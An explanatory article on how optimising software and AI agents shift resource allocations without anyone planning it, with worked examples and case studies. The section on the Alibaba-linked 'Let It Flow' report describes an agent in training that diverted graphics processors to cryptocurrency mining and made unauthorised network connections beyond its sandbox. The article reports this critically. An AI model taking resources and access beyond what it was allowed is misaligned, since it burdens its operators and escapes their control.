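# Unplanned shifts in resource allocation by AI and other optimising systems

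## What an optimising system is, and when its results count as unplanned

Companies and public bodies use software to allocate goods, vehicles, money, computing power and scarce places. Much of that software optimises, meaning it picks the available actions that score best on a measure somebody set beforehand. Sometimes it produces an allocation nobody asked for. For example, a region or a group of customers may end up with less than before, even though the program ran exactly as written and no one in the organisation decided on the change. Operations researchers have studied some of these shifts in supply chains for decades. The subject has become more pressing with AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that take actions, such as placing orders, over many steps.

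### The parts of an optimising system

Suppose a grocery chain supplies forty stores from one warehouse. Every night, its replenishment software calculates how many cases of each product to send to each store. One store is in a small, remote town, where deliveries cost more and customers mostly buy the cheaper brands. Whenever a product runs short, the software sends the remaining cases to other stores. After six months, the town's shelves are half empty most afternoons. The chain's managers never discussed the town, let alone agreed to give it less.

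The *decision variables* are the quantities that the software can set, which tonight are the numbers of cases for each store. The *objective* is the quantity that it maximises or minimises, here expected profit. A *constraint* is a limit that every permitted solution must respect. Write x₁ for the cases that go to the first store, x₂ for the second and so on, and S for the cases in the warehouse. The software searches for the values of x₁, …, x₄₀ that give the largest expected profit while x₁ + … + x₄₀ ≤ S and every load fits its lorry. The best permitted solution is the *optimum*, but it is optimal only for that objective and those constraints. If the chain had added a constraint that every store receives at least twenty cases, the town would have kept its twenty, with some reduction in profit (a later example gives figures).

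The *operator* is the person or organisation that sets up a system, runs it and can change or stop it. The operator is easy to identify for the grocery chain but harder for Flexport (2026), a freight forwarder (a company that arranges shipments for others). Flexport runs an AI agent that pools a customer's shipments from several vendors into one container, and the customer sets the objective by choosing whether to optimise for cost, speed or emissions. Each is therefore the operator of part of the system.

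The grocery chain's owners want customers who still shop there in five years, but nobody can measure that tonight, so the objective uses this week's profit instead. Weekly profit is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing people care about. Real systems need proxies too. Walmart (2025) describes a system called Self-Healing Inventory, which detects overstocks and automatically reroutes supply to the stores that "need it most". A computer can rank stores by need only if a number represents it, and Walmart's post does not give that number. Indira Uppuluri, who heads supply chain technology at the company, told CIO Dive (2026) that her teams try to balance assortment, speed and cost. All three affect a town's share of the supply, which is not itself on her list.

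An optimising system may be a classical solver, which finds the optimum of a written formula, or a model that has learned from data, or an AI agent. An agent's objective is often a sentence in ordinary language, which has to be turned into quantities. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) sets out five levels of autonomy for agents in supply chains. A human owns the goal at every level. At the lowest level, the agent takes primary responsibility only for carrying out tasks. At the second it also forms the tasks, at the third it breaks the goal into sub-goals, and at the top two it interprets the goal. An operator who tells an agent at either of the top two levels to "keep the stores well stocked at reasonable cost" still owns the goal, but has left the agent to interpret what "well stocked" means for the town.

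### Some supply-chain vocabulary

Goods reach the town through several *echelons*, or stages of the supply chain: factory, wholesaler, warehouse, store. Each echelon orders from the one before it, and the time between placing an order and receiving the goods is the *lead time*. An echelon's *backlog* is the orders it has received but cannot yet fill. A store also keeps extra units, its *safety stock*, in case sales during the lead time are higher than expected or a delivery is late. A store that sells an average of ten cases a day and has a lead time of four days needs forty cases to cover expected sales until the delivery arrives. If it keeps fifteen more as safety stock, it should reorder when stock falls to fifty-five.

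These quantities are linked. A longer lead time requires more safety stock, which means larger orders to the previous stage in the supply chain, and swings in orders can grow from stage to stage (the bullwhip effect). Lead times also change. KPMG reports in *The new supply chain mandate* (2026) that supplier deliveries had slowed for sixteen months in a row by the end of March 2026, and advises planners to update their assumptions at least monthly.

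Reordering stock at a fixed level is an old form of automation. In *The Rise of Supply Chains That Adapt*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, operations professor Jeannette Song contrasts it with systems that update forecasts, revise decisions as data arrive and then execute them. The difference affects what people can be said to have planned. A manager who types in a reorder level of fifty-five has chosen that figure, but if software recomputes the level every night for every product in forty stores, a person has chosen the method and not the nightly figures.

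### Chosen, approved or knowingly accepted

An outcome is *unplanned* when it results from a system's operation and no operator chose it, approved it or knowingly accepted it. If a manager sees a simulation in which the town loses a third of its supply, dislikes the result, and switches the software on anyway, the loss does not count as unplanned, because the manager knowingly accepted it.

Approval is harder to define. Somebody at the chain approved the objective "maximise expected profit", but that does not mean they approved every allocation that followed from it. People approve objectives because they cannot foresee the thousands of allocations that will result. Signing off every transfer does not amount to approving the overall pattern either, since a planner who clears four hundred proposals a day may never have seen the total for the town.

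Whether a result counts as unplanned can also change over time. Once the chain's managers notice the empty shelves and leave the software as it is, they have accepted the result, so the same allocation can be unplanned in March and accepted in April. Calling a result unplanned does not excuse managers who avoid looking, since a chain may be at fault precisely because it never checked. Whether some harms leave a responsibility gap, where no one can fairly be held responsible, is a separate question.

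Several other things can empty the town's shelves, and they call for different remedies. One is a software fault. A rough test is whether a correct program, with accurate data and the same objective and constraints, would have produced the same allocation. *Supply Chain Planning 2026*, a report from the consultancy BCG (Garro, Caffrey and colleagues, 2026), describes a medical technology company whose planning system overstated how much its factories had to make, even with accurate demand figures. The system's lead times, capacity limits and stock records did not match actual operations. Within months of correcting them and tightening its planning process, the company had cut the demand signal by about $100 million. A correct program with accurate data would not have produced that excess, so it was a fault, but in the data rather than the code.

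Lawyers at Foley & Lardner, writing on Mondaq, give a harder example, in which an agent that optimises working capital (the money tied up in day-to-day operations) cuts safety stock because its supplier data is outdated. Demand then materialises and the production line stops. If current data would have prevented the cut, the cause is a fault. But the agent might have cut the stock even with current data, because its objective counts the cash tied up in stock and leaves out the cost of a stopped line. In that case, the outcome is unplanned in the strict sense.

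An attack also differs from an unplanned shift, because someone other than the operator chose the result, such as an outsider who diverts the stock by entering false orders. An instructed action is a simpler case, in which the software does what it is told, such as cutting the town's supply when a regional manager tells it to.

The remaining case is a shift in the market. If the town's main employer closes and families move away, sales fall, and so deliveries do too. Thousands of human decisions produced that change, and a clerk with a paper ledger would also have sent less. The distinction is less clear when software magnifies such a change. If demand drops by 10% and deliveries drop by 50%, the market explains only a 10% drop in deliveries, and the rest needs another explanation.

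Writers on the subject often call unplanned outcomes *emergent*, which tends to make them sound mysterious. Trumpler and colleagues, for example, list "unpredictable emergent behavior" among the risks of highly autonomous agents. It is better to drop "unpredictable". An outcome is emergent if it is absent from the specification, meaning what the operator wrote down or asked for, but it may still be fully explicable. Anyone who looked at the delivery costs for the town could have predicted what would happen to it.

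An unplanned result need not be bad. When a Flexport customer chooses to optimise for cost, fuller containers may also reduce emissions, which the customer never requested. An optimiser may also supply a store from a different warehouse without shoppers noticing any effect. The same mechanisms produce good, bad and neutral results, and whether a result is a harm or a windfall depends only on the people it affects.

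### Three levels

In the example so far, the town's shortage arises within one system. The system's objective has no term for the town's supply, and no constraint protects that supply, so the optimal allocation may leave the town short on the first night.

A shift can also build up because a system's decisions affect the data it later uses. If a town's shops run out of stock, their recorded sales fall, the forecast falls with them, and the software sends even less, although every record is accurate. A similar loop can form between AI agents and their supervisors. *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience* (Gieger and Metzger, 2026) recommends that people first validate an agent's proposals, that the company keep those decisions as a structured memory, and that the agent's autonomy grow as the memory does. This is sensible advice, but it means that the record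 the company uses to judge the agent consists partly of the agent's own suggestions.

At the third level, several systems act together, often under different operators. Gieger and Metzger warn that organisations with similar data and optimisation logic "could amplify demand for the same suppliers, transport capacity or inventory". If each company's software picks the same supplier as the best for that company, the supplier may get more orders than it can fill. They give no evidence that this has happened, but the warning is still notable because Metzger heads industry AI at SAP, which sells business software.

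### How far companies let software act without approval

Trumpler and colleagues distinguish an agent's *authority*, the set of decisions it may make, from its *autonomy*, how independently it makes them in practice. Announcements tend to merge the two. C.H. Robinson, an American freight broker, illustrates the difference. In its slides from May, C.H. Robinson (2026) explains that an account team sets a pricing strategy, an AI agent automatically emails quotes to customers, and the team gives feedback to refine the process. People approve the strategy but not each price. Fortune (2026) reports that a quote now takes 31 seconds, whereas a specialist once needed 20 minutes. According to a company release, the agents also handle orders, freight classification and tracking for shipments that fill only part of a truck.

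There is less public evidence about the choice of carrier. The software vendor project44 sells a freight procurement agent and describes its agents as operating "autonomously within defined workflows", which leaves unclear who makes the final choice.

Walmart comes closest to the imagined grocery chain. Its Self-Healing Inventory system automatically moves stock between stores, and Walmart says it has saved more than $55 million. Uppuluri told Supply Chain Dive that the company's systems can correct stock problems "without requiring constant manual intervention" and that forecasting tools can adjust replenishment schedules when demand surges. But she told CIO Dive that in a disruption such as a fire, the systems propose actions and employees carry them out. In an earlier post on its plans for agents, Walmart (2025) said it was still evaluating which actions are suitable for agents to take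 on their own and where human approval remains essential.

The trade press makes stronger claims than the companies do. According to the Foley & Lardner article on Mondaq, agents autonomously manage about 40% of Flexport's freight forwarding, but the article names no source. The figure does not appear in Flexport's February release or in The Loadstar's report of remarks by Flexport's chief executive, Ryan Petersen, at a conference in March. Petersen spoke of accelerating efforts to automate coordination work, and of the company's people solving problems on the ground in more than 40 locations. The 40% figure is too poorly supported to repeat as fact. Flexport does claim that its agent executes container consolidation as well as recommending it, while customers keep control, and that the average saving on freight costs is 10%.

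The decisions that companies have demonstrably handed over to optimising systems are small and frequent: a quote, a transfer between stores, a shared container. Surveys suggest that most companies have not gone even this far. In January 2026 RELEX, a vendor of planning software, surveyed 514 leaders in retail, manufacturing, wholesale and supply chains (The Shelby Report, 2026). In March RELEX (2026) reported that only 10% would trust AI to make fully independent supply chain decisions, while 54% prefer that AI recommend and humans finalise. By June, RELEX's *Supply chain AI in 2026* (2026) described the same 10% as "trusting AI for making critical decisions without human review". The March wording describes willingness, so the 10% is not a count of companies that already work this way.

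Surveys of practice show a similar pattern. Garro and colleagues surveyed more than 180 planning leaders in late 2025 and found that just 7% reported value from agentic or generative AI. They report that even advanced adopters leave complex trade-offs and high-impact decisions to people. The research firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 140 senior leaders in November 2025 and found that 17% were redesigning their processes outright, while the other 83% were adding AI piecemeal or scaling it gradually. Both surveys are about a year old, and agents have improved considerably since, so the figures are probably higher now. KPMG's survey of 462 leaders at American companies with at least $1 billion in revenue suggests wider adoption, with 43% having implemented AI in one or more areas and another 23% scaling it. But "AI" in that survey can mean a demand forecast, which allocates nothing until somebody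 acts on it.

Companies plan to have much more autonomous supply chains than they do now. In the same survey, KPMG (2026) found that 78% plan to reach at least a moderate level of supply chain autonomy by 2027. SupplyChainBrain's *How AI-Driven Autonomy Is Reinventing Supply Chains* summarises a 2025 Accenture survey of 1,000 executives, in which the median company scored 16% on a scale where full autonomy begins at 75%, and was projected to reach 42% within five to ten years. Gartner (2026) expects companies to resolve 60% of supply chain disruptions without human intervention by 2031. According to Uppuluri, Walmart still passes disruptions to its employees.

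## When one system's objective leaves something out

The remote town served by the grocery chain ran short because the objective had no term for the town's supply. A smaller example, with invented figures, shows that a small gain in profit can be enough to cause such a shortage, and that preventing one can cost little.

### Two towns and a hundred units

A company has 100 units of stock to divide between City A and Town B. Customers in City A want 80 units, and the company makes a profit of £5.00 on each one. Customers in Town B want 60, and the profit on each is £4.90. Software that maximises profit fills City A's orders first and sends the remaining 20 units to Town B, for a total profit of £498.

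Suppose a cheaper haulier then raises the profit per unit in B by 20p, to £5.10. The same software now fills B's order first, so B gets 60 units, A gets 40, and the company makes £506. A's supply has halved, although demand and profit per unit there are the same as before.

Only £4 of the company's £8 gain came from moving 40 units out of A. The other £4 would have come anyway, because the 20 units in B would have earned 20p more each even if A had kept its 80 units. The total would then have been £502.

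The sudden jump has a geometric cause. The software maximises 5.00a + pb, where a and b are the units sent to A and B, and p is the profit on a unit in B. The limits are a + b ≤ 100, a ≤ 80 and b ≤ 60, with neither quantity below zero. On a graph, the permitted combinations form a five-sided shape. The company uses all its stock along the edge from the corner (80, 20) to the corner (40, 60). Each step along this edge moves one unit from A to B, which changes the profit by p − 5.00. If p is below £5.00, every step lowers the profit, so the optimum is at (80, 20). If p is above £5.00, every step raises it, so the optimum is at (40, 60). An optimum at a corner is called a *corner solution*. At exactly £5.00, every point on the edge earns £500, and the software may return any of them.

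A's supply therefore stays at 80 while B's profit climbs from £4.90 to £4.99, then drops all at once to 40 when B's profit reaches £5.01. Amaldi's *Foundations of Operations Research* gives a classroom example in which the weight on one of two products can lie anywhere between ½ and 2 without changing the best plan. A manager who sees the plan stay the same through months of small price changes could easily conclude that such changes are harmless.

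Users can get advance warning of such a shift from the solver's report. Lecture notes by Rajgopal (2020) show how two common programs, LINDO and the Excel Solver, report how far each profit figure can move before the solution shifts to a different corner. For the company's original plan, the report would show that B's profit could fall by the whole £4.90 without changing the plan, but could rise by only 10p. Any larger rise would halve the supply of A.

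The jump also depends on the objective being linear, meaning that the sixtieth unit sold in a town earns as much as the first. If each further unit earned a penny less than the one before, the same 20p change would move ten units instead of forty. The software would send A 55 units when B's first unit earned £4.90, and 45 when it earned £5.10.

### What it costs to protect A

Now suppose the managers require that A receive at least 60 units. With B's profit at £5.10 per unit, the best plan sends 60 units to A and 40 to B and earns £504. The requirement reduces profit by £2, or 10p for each of the 20 units it moves back to A.

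That 10p is the constraint's *shadow price*, the rate at which the best achievable result changes as the limit changes. Limits on resources also have shadow prices, which Amaldi defines as the most a company would pay for one more unit of the resource. Without the guarantee, a 101st unit of stock would go to A and earn £5.00, so the stock has a shadow price of £5.00. One more unit of demand in B would move a unit from A to B and add 10p to the profit. Together these two prices account for all the profit: 100 × £5.00 + 60 × £0.10 = £506. This follows from duality. The textbook chapter *Duality Theory and Sensitivity Analysis* explains that every linear problem has a companion problem, the dual, whose solution provides the shadow prices.

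A shadow price holds only within a range. A guarantee of 40 units or fewer costs nothing here, because A gets 40 anyway. Between 40 and 80, each additional unit costs 10p, so restoring A's full supply would cost £4, less than 1% of the profit. The cost is low because the two places are almost equally profitable. If B's profit were £8.00, guaranteeing A its 60 units would cost £60.

Software calculates shadow prices only for constraints that somebody has written down. Nobody wrote a minimum for A, so a report on the original problem would show 10p only against B's demand, as the profit from one more unit of demand there. The report would not show the cost of protecting A, and the managers never had the chance to decide whether A's supply was worth £4 to them. They would have had to notice for themselves that each place's share of the stock had changed. The 10p also measures only the company's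 lost profit, and customers in A who found empty shelves may have lost much more.

### Amazon's same-day delivery areas

In April 2016, Bloomberg published maps of where Amazon Prime members could get same-day delivery. The service was available in 27 American metropolitan areas, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Is Amazon same-day delivery service racist?* In several cities, the areas without the service were mainly Black neighbourhoods.

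Amazon never published a formula, but a spokesman said that the company focused at first on ZIP codes (American postal districts) with a high concentration of Prime members, according to GeekWire. The Map Room's *Amazon, Race, and Same-Day Delivery* lists driving distance to the nearest warehouse as another factor. Distance matters more for same-day delivery than for ordinary parcels because, as Brueck (2016) explained in Fortune, same-day orders cannot go through the postal system and Amazon has to use its own drivers and local couriers. A district with many members near a warehouse gives a driver many stops on a short route. CrystalDave's (2016) post on the forum MetaFilter, *We offer every customer the same price*, quotes a passage in which Bloomberg itself called the approach logical on grounds of cost and efficiency.

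These criteria left out whether people in the same city who paid the same fee would get the same service. Bloomberg found no evidence that Amazon used race in its decisions. But in cities where most Prime members lived in mainly white areas, the density of members correlated strongly with race. Ranking districts by membership would have put many Black districts low on the list, even without any data on race.

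In cities including Atlanta, Chicago, Dallas and Washington, Black residents were about half as likely as white residents to live in an area with the service, according to the Bloomberg figures in MIT Technology Review (2016). The service also left out the Bronx in New York. WBUR's *How To Teach Ethics To Algorithms* (2016) described how it reached everyone in Greater Boston except residents of three ZIP codes in Roxbury. Roxbury's population was roughly 59% Black and 15% white. Distance from a warehouse is a poor explanation there, because Amazon delivered to the districts on every side. The Bloomberg comparison counts all residents, not only Prime members, so it measures unequal access across a city rather than the number of subscribers who missed out.

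Amazon's vice president for global communications, Craig Berman, replied, "Demographics play no role in it. Zero," as quoted in Boston magazine's *Amazon Offers Same-Day Delivery Everywhere in Boston—Except Roxbury*. That may well be true of the inputs, but Bloomberg's maps showed the result. One customer in Washington told Bloomberg that Amazon was offering different services to people in the same city "who don't look like you". Consumerist's *In 6 Cities, Amazon Same-Day Delivery Available In More White ZIP Codes* (2016) took this to mean that the cause hardly matters as long as the effect continues.

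Berman also called it misleading to look so closely at a service that was new and still growing. He said it would eventually reach every ZIP code in its cities, but gave no timetable. *Reflections on Amazon same-day delivery excluding Roxbury* (2018), a blog post, quotes Bloomberg's response that Amazon had announced 12 new same-day cities since the reporters first contacted it in February, but had not extended the service to the excluded Black districts in the old ones. This would be expected if the aim is to reach the most members for the money, because the densest districts of a new city may score better than the gaps in an old one. Growth alone would then fill the gaps last. Residents of a district without the service also have less reason to join Prime, which could keep the district's score low.

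Within a week of the story becoming public, Amazon confirmed that it would begin same-day delivery in Roxbury. The Map Room noted a further announcement the following month about excluded neighbourhoods and boroughs. Adding particular districts resembles guaranteeing A its 60 units, since it protects those places but can leave the objective unchanged. Amazon gave no figure for the cost, but the speed of the change suggests that cost had not prevented it earlier.

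It is unclear how well this case fits, for two reasons. Amazon said what it looked for but not how it drew the maps, so software may have ranked the districts or people may have picked them from a spreadsheet. The gaps may also have stopped being unplanned before the public read about them. If Bloomberg's questions in February made Amazon aware of the pattern, then by April the company had knowingly accepted it, at least for the time being.

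### The UK's liver offering scheme

Amazon could correct its map by spending money, but a hospital system with too few livers can help one patient sooner only by making another wait. About 700 people in the UK are waiting for a liver transplant at any time, according to agediscrimination.info.

Until March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body in charge of organ donation, offered livers to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose among its own patients by estimated need. It then replaced this with a national scheme for livers from brain-dead donors. A computer now scores most adults on the national list against each available liver, and the patient with the highest score gets the offer. Doctors still decide whether to accept it.

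The objective is the Transplant Benefit Score. Allen, Taylor and colleagues built it from two statistical models, which they describe in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. One model predicts how long a patient would survive on the waiting list, and the other how long the patient would survive after a transplant. The score is the second prediction minus the first, so it estimates how much life the liver would add. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* gives the aims as gaining more years of life from the available livers and reducing deaths on the list.

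The proxy differs from the first aim because the score covers only the next five years. When the scheme began, its designers had too little long-term data to look further ahead. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response from seven patient organisations, points out that the five-year limit understates the benefit for younger people.

In an invented example, a 30-year-old would live 3.5 of the next five years without a transplant and 4.7 with one, for a score of 1.2. A 65-year-old would live 2.0 years without one and 4.3 with one, for a score of 2.3, and so gets the liver. Over a lifetime, though, the transplant would add 30 years for the younger patient and 10 for the older. Giving the liver to the younger patient would therefore lose 1.1 years of life over the five-year period but gain 20 over the two lifetimes. A shadow price reflects any omission in the objective used to calculate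 it, and because this objective leaves out years after the fifth, the gain is counted as a loss.

The score also leaves out how people live while they wait. In the joint response, one patient describes waiting more than three years and being too ill to work by the second. The organisations accept that the scheme isn't meant to equalise waiting times, but they want quality of life to count.

Before the scheme, patients aged 26 to 39 waited an average of 172 days for a transplant, about 40 days longer than patients over 60. By 2023 the gap had grown to more than 200 days, according to BBC figures relayed by TechInformed. The BBC's headline figure for younger patients was a gap of 156 days, which probably covers a wider age range. Part of the gap predates the algorithm, and the pandemic also disrupted transplants in these years.

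There is other evidence that the scheme changed who got livers. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, shows that the median age of adults joining the list for non-emergency transplants was 55 in the year before the scheme and stayed between 54 and 56 afterwards. Yet the mix of ages among recipients of livers from brain-death donors changed by more than chance would explain, and a change in who applied is unlikely to account for it. A 2024 modelling study in *The Lancet Healthy Longevity*, which the joint response quotes, traced the effect to the score itself. It found that predicted benefit rises so much with age that some older patients who are not ill enough to join the list would outscore many younger patients with severe disease.

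Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist at the University of Birmingham, told the Financial Times that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority "no matter how ill", according to AI Snake Oil's *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* Some younger patients do get livers, because transplant centres still choose who receives those from donors who died after their hearts stopped. These livers accounted for about a quarter of the transplants in the scheme's first seven and a half years. PSC Support, whose members have a bile-duct disease that often begins in their twenties or thirties, calls this discretion a lifeline for some of them.

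The argument reached the medical journals in March 2023, when The Lancet published *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and colleagues, 2023). The letter argued that patients and clinicians must be able to understand the basis for such decisions. The joint response cites this letter and *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm* (Stutchfield, Attia and colleagues, 2023) on an unintended consequence for patients with hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common cancer that starts in the liver. It adds that the scheme's operators adjusted the algorithm to address the problem, and asks whether the change worked.

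*UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm* (Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues, 2023), a reply in the same journal from other clinicians at hospitals in Leeds and London, defended the score. According to a reader's summary on the site AI as Normal Technology, they argued that young cancer patients tend to have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. If so, a low score for those patients may be medically sound. Varuna Aluvihare, one of the four who signed the reply, also co-wrote the paper by Allen and colleagues, so the reply was partly a defence of his own work.

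NHS Blood and Transplant told the BBC that difficult decisions have to be made and that the system is saving lives, as quoted in Super Punch's *The UK's liver transplant matching algorithm discriminated against young people* (2024). Deaths on the waiting list fell in the first two years, but the longer record is less clear. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the yearly figure has ranged from 6% to 12%.

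The reply also bears on whether the longer waits were unplanned. Allen and colleagues tested the score by simulating which patients in a separate group would have received livers. If that simulation, run before the launch, showed more livers going to older people, the designers accepted the shift from the start. Otherwise, the shift was unplanned until monitoring or complaints revealed it. Either way, the organisation had knowingly accepted the longer waits by the time it defended them as the result of difficult decisions.

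Corrections have been slow. The organisation updated the score's statistical estimates in October 2022. In May 2023, it set the factor for whether a patient was in hospital to zero in the models for patients without cancer. It acted much faster on a software fault. On 11 September 2019, an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes accidentally introduced an untested change to the liver scheme, which altered how many patients appeared as candidates for a liver. The organisation removed the change eight days later. Everyone could agree that this change was a mistake, whereas setting a new weight for age means deciding which patients should wait longer.

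A formal review reported in 2025. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a September response to the draft report, describes the review's main recommendations. These were that the new score should be based on need, with quality of life among the measures, and should not use age as an unadjusted variable. Patients should also be able to appeal, and a public tool should let people calculate a score. PSC Support also complained that changes agreed under the existing scheme had gone unimplemented for more than five years.

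NHS Blood and Transplant's *Medical Director Bulletin* (2025) announced in December that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe appears to be the co-author of the critical Lancet letter. In July 2026, the organisation's website still described the Transplant Benefit Score as the method in use.

### When the objective leaves the means open

A solver that allocates stock can change only the quantities its designers give it, so it cannot hire a lorry or sell the warehouse. An AI agent that writes and runs code can take far more actions, and nobody can list them all in advance. An operator may specify the result perfectly well but say nothing about most of the ways to reach it, or about what else the agent may do along the way.

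*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report from a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, gives an example. The team used *reinforcement learning* to train ROME, an agent for programming and similar tasks. In this method, the agent attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For programming tasks, the scoring uses tests that check whether the agent's code works. The agent was supposed to work inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limited what it could reach.

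According to the report, the agent diverted some of the team's graphics processors from its training to mining cryptocurrency, a way of earning digital coins by doing calculations. The report adds that this raised costs and exposed the team to legal and reputational risk. The agent also made unauthorised network connections. The agent was not instructed to do any of this, and its tasks did not require it.

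The training scores showed no sign of a problem, but Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team at first suspected an ordinary cause, such as badly configured network controls or an outside attacker. However, the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs. The team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent had started the steps that led to the traffic.

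The published evidence for all this is thin. The account fills a few paragraphs of a long report mainly about training agents, and the mining itself gets one sentence. The team does not say how many processors the agent diverted or for how long, when the incidents happened, how many runs they affected, or whether the mining earned anything. It also publishes none of the logs, so readers have to trust its interpretation. The team first writes that the firewall detected traffic "consistent with" mining, but later states more confidently that its members observed the mining itself.

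The cause is even less certain. The report calls the incidents "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning, which suggests that the agent was pursuing something useful for its task. Extra computing power might help with many tasks, but mining uses it up, and the report does not explain how coins would have raised the agent's score. The agent may have tried actions that the scoring did not penalise. Alternatively, the training tasks drew on more than 20,000 public software repositories, and some of that outside code may have started the mining when the agent ran it. That would make the mining closer to an attack than to an unplanned outcome. The team's reading of its logs counts against this explanation, but readers cannot check that reading without the logs.

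In response, the team built training tasks with hidden security traps and paired them with examples of safe behaviour, so that the agent would learn to avoid the traps. It also called for more systematic research into the problem.

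## When a system's decisions change the data it learns from

The company that divided 100 units between City A and Town B knew how many units customers in each place wanted. Shops rarely know this, because their sales records don't include what customers would have bought if there had been more stock. This creates the loop mentioned earlier, in which the forecast determines how much stock a shop receives, the stock limits its sales, and the recorded sales go into the next forecast.

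### Sales hidden by empty shelves

Suppose a shop sells fresh bread and throws away any loaves left at closing time. Demand alternates between 80 and 120 loaves a day, so it averages 100. Each morning the shop stocks the number of loaves its software forecasts. Each evening the software sets a new forecast, the average of the old one and the day's recorded sales.

| Day | Forecast and stock | Demand | Recorded sales | Next forecast |
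|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80 | 80 | 90 |
| 2 | 90 | 120 | 90 | 90 |
| 3 | 90 | 80 | 80 | 85 |
| 4 | 85 | 120 | 85 | 85 |
| 5 | 85 | 80 | 80 | 82.5 |

After a quiet day, the forecast moves halfway towards 80. On a busy day the shop sells out, so recorded sales equal the forecast and the forecast doesn't rise. Over time it falls towards 80, although customers still want 100 loaves a day on average. The shop would miss a tenth of its possible sales if it always stocked 100 loaves, but it misses a fifth when it stocks 80. If the software had counted all 120 customers on busy days, the forecast would eventually have alternated between about 93 and 107.

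Statisticians call such sales records *censored*. If D is demand and y is stock, recorded sales are min(D, y), the smaller of the two. As *Thompson Sampling for Repeated Newsvendor* (2025) explains, a seller learns the exact demand only when some stock is left over. After selling out, the seller knows only that demand was at least y.

The manager would see no warning in the shop's own figures. The gap between forecast and recorded sales is 20 loaves on day 1, 10 on day 3, 5 on day 5 and zero on every busy day, so the software appears to be getting more accurate. Deleting the sold-out days from the record does not help in this example, because those days never changed the forecast.

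A temporary shortage can also become permanent. If a strike at the bakery limits the shop to 50 loaves for long enough, the forecast falls to about 50. When the strike ends, the shop orders 50, sells 50 and keeps forecasting 50.

Real shops reduce the effect by holding safety stock. If the shop stocked 20% more than its forecast, the forecast would settle between about 89 and 98, which is still too low but much better than 80. How badly real retailers are affected depends on how they treat their sales records. According to *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (2026), many of them choose a stocking policy from past sales and then apply it fairly steadily, without varying stock to learn about demand. The paper warns that treating those sales as an unbiased measure of demand ignores the effect of past stock levels.

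### The spiral-down effect

Airlines have a version of this problem that even a full count of disappointed customers would not solve. An airline that sells the same seats at two fares has to decide how many to hold back for the higher fare, a number called the *protection level*. Under the standard method, Littlewood's rule, the airline holds back another seat as long as the chance of selling it at the high fare, multiplied by that fare, exceeds the low fare. The airline estimates that chance from a forecast of high-fare demand, which it updates after each flight.

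*Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) studies what happens when an airline forecasts high-fare demand from past high-fare sales and does not account for the fact that some customers would pay either fare. Those customers buy the cheap ticket whenever they can. High-fare sales fall, so the forecast falls, and the airline reserves fewer seats for high-fare customers. More cheap tickets then go on sale, and high-fare sales fall again.

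In an earlier version with the same title, Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004) give the example of a plane with 100 seats, a high fare of 1 and a low fare of 0.7. Three groups of customers arrive in turn, averaging 50 people each. The first group will buy only low-fare tickets, the second will buy either kind, and the third will buy only high-fare tickets. The best policy is to protect 95 seats for the high fare. The airline's model leaves out the flexible group and assumes 75 customers of each remaining kind, so the airline protects only 70 seats.

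Ignoring random variation, that mistake lowers revenue from 98.5 to 91. The airline then starts to learn from its sales. In ten simulated runs, the protection level fell from 100 to zero, the worst possible value. With no seats protected, every seat sells at the low fare and revenue is 70, which is less than the airline would have earned by never updating its wrong model.

Unlike the bread shop, this airline cannot solve its problem by counting everyone who asks for an expensive ticket after the plane is full, because a flexible customer who has already bought a cheap ticket never asks for an expensive one. Kleywegt and colleagues point out that "demand for class-1 tickets" is not a well-defined quantity here, because it depends on what else is on sale. But the spiral is not inevitable. They prove that protection levels converge under certain conditions, in many cases downwards, and describe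 a market without flexible customers in which Littlewood's rule works.

### Stable predictions and good ones

The bread and airline seat examples both involve predictions that change what they predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) offers a general theory of such predictions. In its example, a bank judges a borrower likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

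Write θ for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and D(θ) for the data that appear once people act on that model's predictions. The loss ℓ(z; θ) is the penalty for the model's error on a piece of data z. A model θ_S is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower expected loss on the data that θ_S itself produces:

θ_S = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ_S).

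Retraining a stable model returns the same model. A model θ_O is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest loss once the data change along with the model:

θ_O = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

The two definitions differ only in the source of the data, but because of this a stable model can differ from the best one. A version of Perdomo and colleagues' coin example, with numbers added, illustrates this. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.7 when the model predicts a probability of 0.5, and each increase of 0.1 in the prediction raises the true probability by 0.02. Retraining moves the prediction from 0.5 to 0.7, then to 0.74, then to 0.748, and so on towards 0.75. At 0.75 the prediction equals the true probability, so retraining no longer changes it.

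Yet the best prediction is about 0.83. This is too high, since the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time, but it makes the outcome more certain and therefore easier to predict. The average squared error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 at the stable point. Ordinary retraining never finds this better model because each round treats the existing data as fixed.

Retraining is guaranteed to converge to a single stable point if ε < γ/β. Here ε is the most the data can shift per unit change in the parameters, γ is a lower bound on the curvature of the loss around its minimum, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most εβ/γ, so the models get closer if this factor is below 1.

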